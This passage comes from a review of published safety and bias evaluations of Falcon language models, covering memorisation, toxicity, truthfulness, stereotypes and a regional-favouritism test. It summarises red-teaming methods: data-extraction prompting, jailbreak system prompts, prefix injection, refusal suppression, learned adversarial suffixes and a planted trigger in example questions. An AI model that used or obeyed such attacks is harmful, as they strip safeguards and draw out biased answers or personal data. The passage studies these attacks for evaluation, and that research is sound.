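Researchers who study memorisation try to make a model repeat its training text, whether or not that text is harmful. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how much of a model's training data an outsider could recover without having seen it. They prompted each model with short random snippets from Wikipedia and had it generate a billion tokens.

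The main difficulty was recognising training text in the output, because the developers of most of these models had not published their full datasets. The team combined four large public datasets into a nine-terabyte corpus, including 1,080 gigabytes of RefinedWeb, Falcon's main source. They then built an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can look up a passage in this index much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole corpus.

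A passage counted as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the corpus exactly. To choose that length, the team compared the datasets with news articles written after the datasets were created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded repetitive output such as blank space and lists of numbers.

| Base model | Share of output memorised | Distinct 50-token sequences found |
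|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.094% | 108,787 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.122% | 199,520 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |

Falcon-7B's rate was less than a quarter of LLaMA 7B's and about a seventh of Mistral 7B's. Mistral produced 13 times as many distinct sequences as Falcon-7B. One sentence in the paper suggests that Mistral may memorise less than Falcon, but this contradicts the paper's figures. Falcon-40B memorised more than Falcon-7B although it was trained on a third less text, which fits the general finding that larger models memorise more.

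A plausible reason for Falcon's low rates is that TII removed duplicates from the training data. TII had cut repeated runs of more than 50 tokens, almost exactly the length of passage that Nasr's team looked for.

Two other explanations fit Falcon's low rate less well. Nasr and colleagues note that a model will seem to memorise less if the corpus resembles its training data less, but the corpus contained a large part of Falcon's training data, which should have made Falcon's copying easier to catch. They also attribute the low rates of OPT, an older family of Meta models, to short training. Falcon-7B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, which is a lot for a model of its size, yet it had a lower rate than OPT 6.7B.

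The same paper contains some evidence against the deduplication explanation. The researchers tested versions of Pythia trained on ordinary and deduplicated data, and the deduplicated version had the higher rate at both sizes: 0.578 against 0.453 percent for the 1.4B model, and 0.596 against 0.548 percent for the 6.9B model. One possible reason is that removing duplicates shrinks a dataset, so a training run of the same length repeats it more often. If so, TII's decision not to train on any source more than once may have mattered as much as its deduplication, though the experiment can't separate the two effects for Falcon.

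All these rates are lower bounds. The corpus lacks part of Falcon's training data, so the program would have missed anything the models copied from that part. It also missed passages with even one word changed, unless 50 tokens in a row still matched.

The counts of distinct sequences fall further short of the true totals, because a model keeps producing new passages as it generates more text. The team estimated from how often sequences recurred that Falcon-7B could produce at least 606,316 of them and Falcon-40B at least 1,287,433. Such estimates can be far too low. For GPT-Neo 6B, an open model whose training data is public, the same method gave about 3.6 million, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. Even that output contained only 35 percent of the passages that earlier researchers had shown the model could complete from their opening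 words.

Nasr and colleagues did not test Falcon's Instruct versions. Their work on ChatGPT showed that chat tuning can hide memorised text without removing it. ChatGPT seemed to repeat almost none of its training text until they found a prompt that made it abandon its usual chat style. An attacker wouldn't need such a prompt to extract text from Falcon, because TII also published the base models. The harm would probably be limited in most cases, since the training text came mostly from public web pages, but a model can still reproduce someone's personal details after the original page is gone.

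## Toxicity, social bias and truthfulness

Instruction tuning made Falcon-7B less toxic and less biased in ordinary use, but attacks could undo much of the improvement. The tuning barely changed how often the model gave answers that were both true and informative. Some of Falcon's best bias and fairness scores are misleading, because a model can get them by giving everyone the same answer or by not really answering.

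### Eight scores for Falcon-7B

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, built a large set of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then ran it on six open models. They call one of these "Falcon-7B", the name of the base model, but they may mean Falcon-7B-Instruct, since at least four of the other five were tuned. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Falcon-7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-4 |
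|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Continuing text without abuse | 39.00 | 80.00 | 41.00 |
| Stereotype bias | Seldom agreeing with stereotypes | 87.00 | 97.60 | 77.00 |
| Adversarial robustness | Correct answers about text altered to mislead | 43.98 | 51.01 | 64.04 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unfamiliar styles and recent events | 51.45 | 75.65 | 87.55 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Correct answers despite misleading examples | 33.95 | 55.54 | 77.94 |
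| Privacy | Not revealing personal details | 70.26 | 97.39 | 66.11 |
| Machine ethics | Telling wrong acts from acceptable ones | 50.28 | 40.58 | 76.60 |
| Fairness | Equal rates of positive predictions across groups | 100.00 | 100.00 | 63.67 |

To measure toxicity, the team had each model continue each prompt several times and scored the results with Perspective API, which TII had also used on RefinedWeb. The team averaged the highest score for each prompt and subtracted that average from 1. Falcon's score of 39 therefore means that its most toxic continuations averaged about 0.61 on Perspective's scale of 0 to 1, not that 61 percent of its output was toxic.

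The 39 is itself an average of eight conditions:

| Prompts given to Falcon-7B | Benign system prompt | Adversarial system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, non-toxic | 72.48 | 51.48 |
| Standard benchmark, toxic | 33.03 | 26.31 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 to provoke toxicity | 48.07 | 24.04 |
| Written by GPT-4 to provoke toxicity | 38.01 | 17.58 |
| Average | 47.90 | 29.85 |

The adversarial system prompt, a jailbreak, lowered Falcon's average score by 18 points and GPT-4's by about 69, from 76 to 6.5. The two models' overall scores are almost the same (39 and 41), but GPT-4 was much safer than Falcon under normal instructions and much less safe under hostile ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is easier to corrupt because it follows instructions more precisely. Falcon's smaller drop probably reflects a weak grasp of instructions, which is not a safety feature.

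The stereotype score of 87 has a similar problem. The researchers showed the model stereotyped statements and counted how often it agreed. Falcon agreed 21 percent of the time under a benign system prompt, but only 9 percent of the time under a prompt telling it to be biased against the group in question. A model that could follow the instruction would have agreed more often, as GPT-4 did when its rate rose from 1 to 60 percent. Since the formula counts only agreement, a rambling or irrelevant reply improves the score as much as a clear objection does.

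For fairness, the formula is

Fairness = 100 × (1 − (M₁ + M₂ + M₃) / 3),

where each M is the average gap between demographic groups in how often the model makes a positive prediction. M₁ comes from prompts without examples, M₂ from prompts with demographically unbalanced examples and M₃ from prompts with balanced ones. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap in any setting and scores 100, however poor its predictions.

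Falcon scored exactly 100 in all three settings, probably because it gave the same answer for everyone. If a model instead made positive predictions at random for half the people in two groups of 100, the chance of exactly equal counts would be about 6 percent in one setting and about one in 5,600 in all three. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker prediction. Three other open models scored 100 too, while GPT-4, the best model on three of the eight dimensions, had the lowest fairness score.

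Falcon scored 50.28 on an ethics test of whether acts are wrong, which is no better than random guessing, at about 50. It still beat Llama 2 7B chat, which accepted about 95 percent of the immoral acts when the researchers added jailbreaks or excuses.

Two of the more technical tests found clearer weaknesses. One planted a trigger in the example questions and paired it with a wrong answer. When the trigger reappeared, Falcon gave that wrong answer about 94 percent of the time. In the privacy tests, it seldom produced email addresses from a public archive of emails from the company Enron, but it leaked personal details mentioned earlier in a conversation at an average rate of 43 percent.

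### Toxicity and truthfulness before and after tuning

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta used two public benchmarks to test named base and instruct versions of Falcon, so their results show more clearly what tuning changed. One of these, ToxiGen, contains sentences about 13 minority groups, some harmless and some indirectly hateful. The model continues each sentence, and a classifier decides whether the continuation is toxic.

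TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics, written so that people with common misconceptions would get them wrong. Two versions of GPT-3, trained as judges, rate each answer for truth and informativeness. The informativeness rating is necessary because an answer can avoid falsehood by having no substance.

| Model | Toxic on ToxiGen | True on TruthfulQA | Informative | True and informative |
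|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 14.53% | 29.01% | 96.08% | 25.95% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 7.89% | 41.00% | 85.68% | 28.03% |
| Falcon-40B | 23.44% | 44.80% | 95.23% | 40.39% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 39.53% | 93.02% | 33.29% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.00% | 60.59% | 96.45% | 57.04% |
| ChatGPT | 0.20% | 79.92% | 98.53% | 78.46% |

Tuning roughly halved Falcon-7B's toxicity. Falcon-7B-Instruct was less toxic than MPT-7B-Instruct, another open model, which had a toxicity rate of 16.33 percent. But it was much more toxic than models with heavy safety training, whose rates were close to zero.

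Falcon-7B had the lowest toxicity of the 12 base models compared, and all the others scored above 21 percent. TII's web filter can't be the main reason, because Falcon-40B was trained on the same mix of data and scored 23.44 percent. Falcon-40B was more toxic than Falcon-7B for all 13 groups, with the highest rates for prompts about Jewish people (29.85 percent), Mexicans (29.61) and people with mental disabilities (29.10).

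Falcon-7B-Instruct gave true answers 12 percentage points more often than Falcon-7B, but about 10 of those points came from answers that were true but uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 2 points. Size made a much bigger difference, since Falcon-40B gave true and informative answers about 14 points more often than Falcon-7B.

Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* reports a TruthfulQA score of 41.65 for Falcon-40B on the Open LLM Leaderboard. That is close to Meta's 40.39, but the two scores measure different things. The leaderboard used a multiple-choice version, which checks the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers, while Meta's team had the models write their own answers.

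Short answers may also have made Falcon look safer. Touvron and colleagues had people rate responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. They found that a tuned Falcon model (called only "Falcon" in their discussion) typically wrote just one or two sentences, which left less room for unsafe content but made the answers less helpful. Falcon did particularly well on single messages and much worse in longer conversations. The team suggests that Falcon's tuning may have lacked multi-turn examples, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the Baize dialogues that made up most of the tuning data for both Falcon instruct models.

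### Stereotypes about social groups

*How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024) tested seven tuned models for toxic stereotypes, and Falcon-7B-Instruct produced by far the most. Using a method borrowed from studies of search-engine autocompletion, the test gave each model unfinished questions such as "Why are older women", covering more than 170 social groups, and had it write up to 20 more tokens. A classifier trained on ToxiGen labelled 162 of Falcon's completions as toxic, compared with at most 12 for any other model. A system prompt asking for safe behaviour raised Falcon's count to 222.

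One measure, which recognised a refusal only at the start of a response, found no refusals by Falcon. It missed the cases, which were common, where Falcon completed the stereotype before adding an apology. A second method, which used a language model to classify the whole response, counted 29 percent of responses as refusals.

Much of the gap between Falcon and the other models came from formatting. Leidinger and Rogers wrapped each prompt in a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The other models had been tuned as chatbots with such templates, but TII had tuned Falcon without one. When the researchers removed the templates, Falcon produced 90 toxic completions, the fewest of any model, while the others produced between 106 and 155 each. When they added the safety prompt without a template, Falcon produced 221, again the most of any model. The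 comparison with templates is a fair guide to how the models behave as chatbots, but a weaker guide to what they learned from their training data.

Leidinger and Rogers note that their findings differ from those of Vidgen and colleagues, who found almost no unsafe responses from Falcon. The results conflict less than they appear to, because Vidgen's team asked Falcon-40B-Instruct for help with plainly harmful acts, whereas Leidinger and Rogers tested Falcon-7B-Instruct and never openly asked for anything harmful. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to avoid insulting generalisations.

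Touvron and colleagues measured a subtler bias in the tone of text about different groups. They had models continue sentences from Wikipedia and scored the sentiment of the original words and the continuation together, from −1 to 1. Falcon-7B averaged 0.21 for American actors and 0.33 for actresses, and tuning narrowed the gap, with averages of 0.32 and 0.36. Every Llama base model had a gap at least as wide as Falcon-7B's. Part of these gaps may come from the Wikipedia text itself.

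### Attacks designed to produce biased answers

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, tested how models respond to deliberate attempts to elicit prejudiced answers, using 100 prompts each for race, gender and religion. Some prompts were direct requests for examples of a group's supposed failings, and others were invitations to agree with a slur. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was biased.

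The team tried three attacks. Prefix injection tells the model to start its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". Refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot". The learned attack adds a suffix found with Zou and colleagues' method, using 25 separate prompts for each type of bias.

The team also calculated a "jailbreak rate", the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of typical refusals. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of biased answers and the second is the jailbreak rate.

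| Attack on Falcon-7B-Instruct | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% / 58% | 32% / 92% | 16% / 38% |
| Prefix injection | 33% / 91% | 40% / 100% | 27% / 91% |
| Refusal suppression | 33% / 62% | 38% / 93% | 26% / 53% |
| Learned attack | 39% / 56% | 46% / 90% | 66% / 91% |

The jailbreak rate predicts bias poorly. On religion, prefix injection and the learned attack both had a jailbreak rate of 91 percent, but prefix injection produced biased answers 27 percent of the time and the learned attack 66 percent. On race, the learned attack slightly lowered the jailbreak rate but raised the share of biased answers from 23 to 39 percent. Like Paulus and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that keyword matching produced both false positives and false negatives. One answer, for instance, apologised and then listed reasons why Hindus were inferior.

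With 100 prompts per category, the rise on religion is far too large to be due to chance. The rise on gender, from 32 to 46 percent, is only just larger than chance could explain.

| Model | Race, no attack → learned attack | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4% → 9% | 18% → 22% | 11% → 21% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 23% → 39% | 32% → 46% | 16% → 66% |
| Falcon-7B | 48% → 52% | 60% → 64% | 40% → 60% |
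| Pythia 6.9B | 55% → 88% | 58% → 83% | 63% → 89% |

Falcon-7B-Instruct falls between Llama 2, which had safety training, and Pythia, a base model. Without an attack, it gave about half as many biased answers as Falcon-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning may have included steps to reduce bias, but TII's model card mentions none. Imitation of ChatGPT is a better explanation, and the jailbreak rates support it. On religion, 62 percent of Falcon-7B-Instruct's answers contained a refusal phrase, compared with 9 percent of Falcon-7B's. This is the most direct evidence that Falcon learned to refuse from its tuning data, although it doesn't show which part of the data was responsible.

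Under the learned attack on religion, that benefit disappeared, and the instruct model was slightly more biased than the base model. A defensive warning to ignore distorted text only reduced the rate from 66 to 58 percent.

The team also trained a single suffix on all three types of bias, but the paper contradicts itself about the results. According to the text, this suffix worked consistently better on Falcon than suffixes trained on one type. In the results table, however, its rates are lower, at 30 percent on race, 38 on gender and 31 on religion, against 39, 46 and 66 for the single-type suffixes. The table labels the model "Falcon-7B", but the rates are also lower than the base model's. The claim does hold for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the team most likely listed Falcon with them by mistake.

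Human raters checked GPT-4's judgments of three other models, but not of Falcon. Zhao and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratings, but they compared only 12 pairs of averages for each type of bias, and some pairs were far apart. For one attack on Vicuna, the rate of religious bias was 69 percent by GPT-4's ratings and 45 percent by the human raters'. An error of that size would not account for all of Falcon's 50-point rise in religious bias, but it could easily account for the smaller rises.

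### Whether Falcon-40B-Instruct favours Abu Dhabi

In June 2023, a user noticed that a Falcon chatbot offered to talk about Abu Dhabi, which the user had never mentioned. The user wondered whether TII, which is based there, had steered the model to praise the city, and tested this on Falcon-40B-Instruct. *Falcon-Instruct-40b* (2023), a post on the machine-learning experiment tracking platform Weights & Biases, reports the results.

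The author asked the model 40 questions about each of 14 places: Abu Dhabi, Dubai and 12 countries. The questions covered topics such as political controversies and social inequality, and the author asked each one five times because the answers varied. The author then hid the place's name by replacing it with "[country]", and GPT-3.5 labelled every answer positive, negative or neutral.

Abu Dhabi had the smallest share of negative answers and Dubai the second smallest. Dubai had the largest share of positive answers, followed by Abu Dhabi.

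One possible cause was the chatbot's system prompt, which said that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi had built Falcon. When the experiment was repeated with other places in that sentence, Abu Dhabi's low rank by share of negative answers hardly changed. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the altered prompts still named TII, which the model could have associated with Abu Dhabi from its training data.

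The post is informal, and the author describes it as spare-time work meant to start a discussion. Its "Conclusions" section contains only the words "COMING SOON". The post gives a total of 22,800 calls to the model, but its own multiplication (40 × 5 × 14 × 8) comes to 22,400, and it lists nine places for the system prompt, not eight.

The ranking may well be real, but deliberate steering is only one possible explanation. Much of the English text online about the cities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai promotes tourism and business, while text about countries like Russia or Mexico includes more war and crime. A model trained on ordinary web pages might therefore favour the two cities without any intervention by TII. Even with the name hidden, an answer could still have revealed the place by mentioning the emirate's rulers or landmarks. Asking the base model and other developers' models the same questions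 would help to separate these explanations, and the post lists both tests as open questions.
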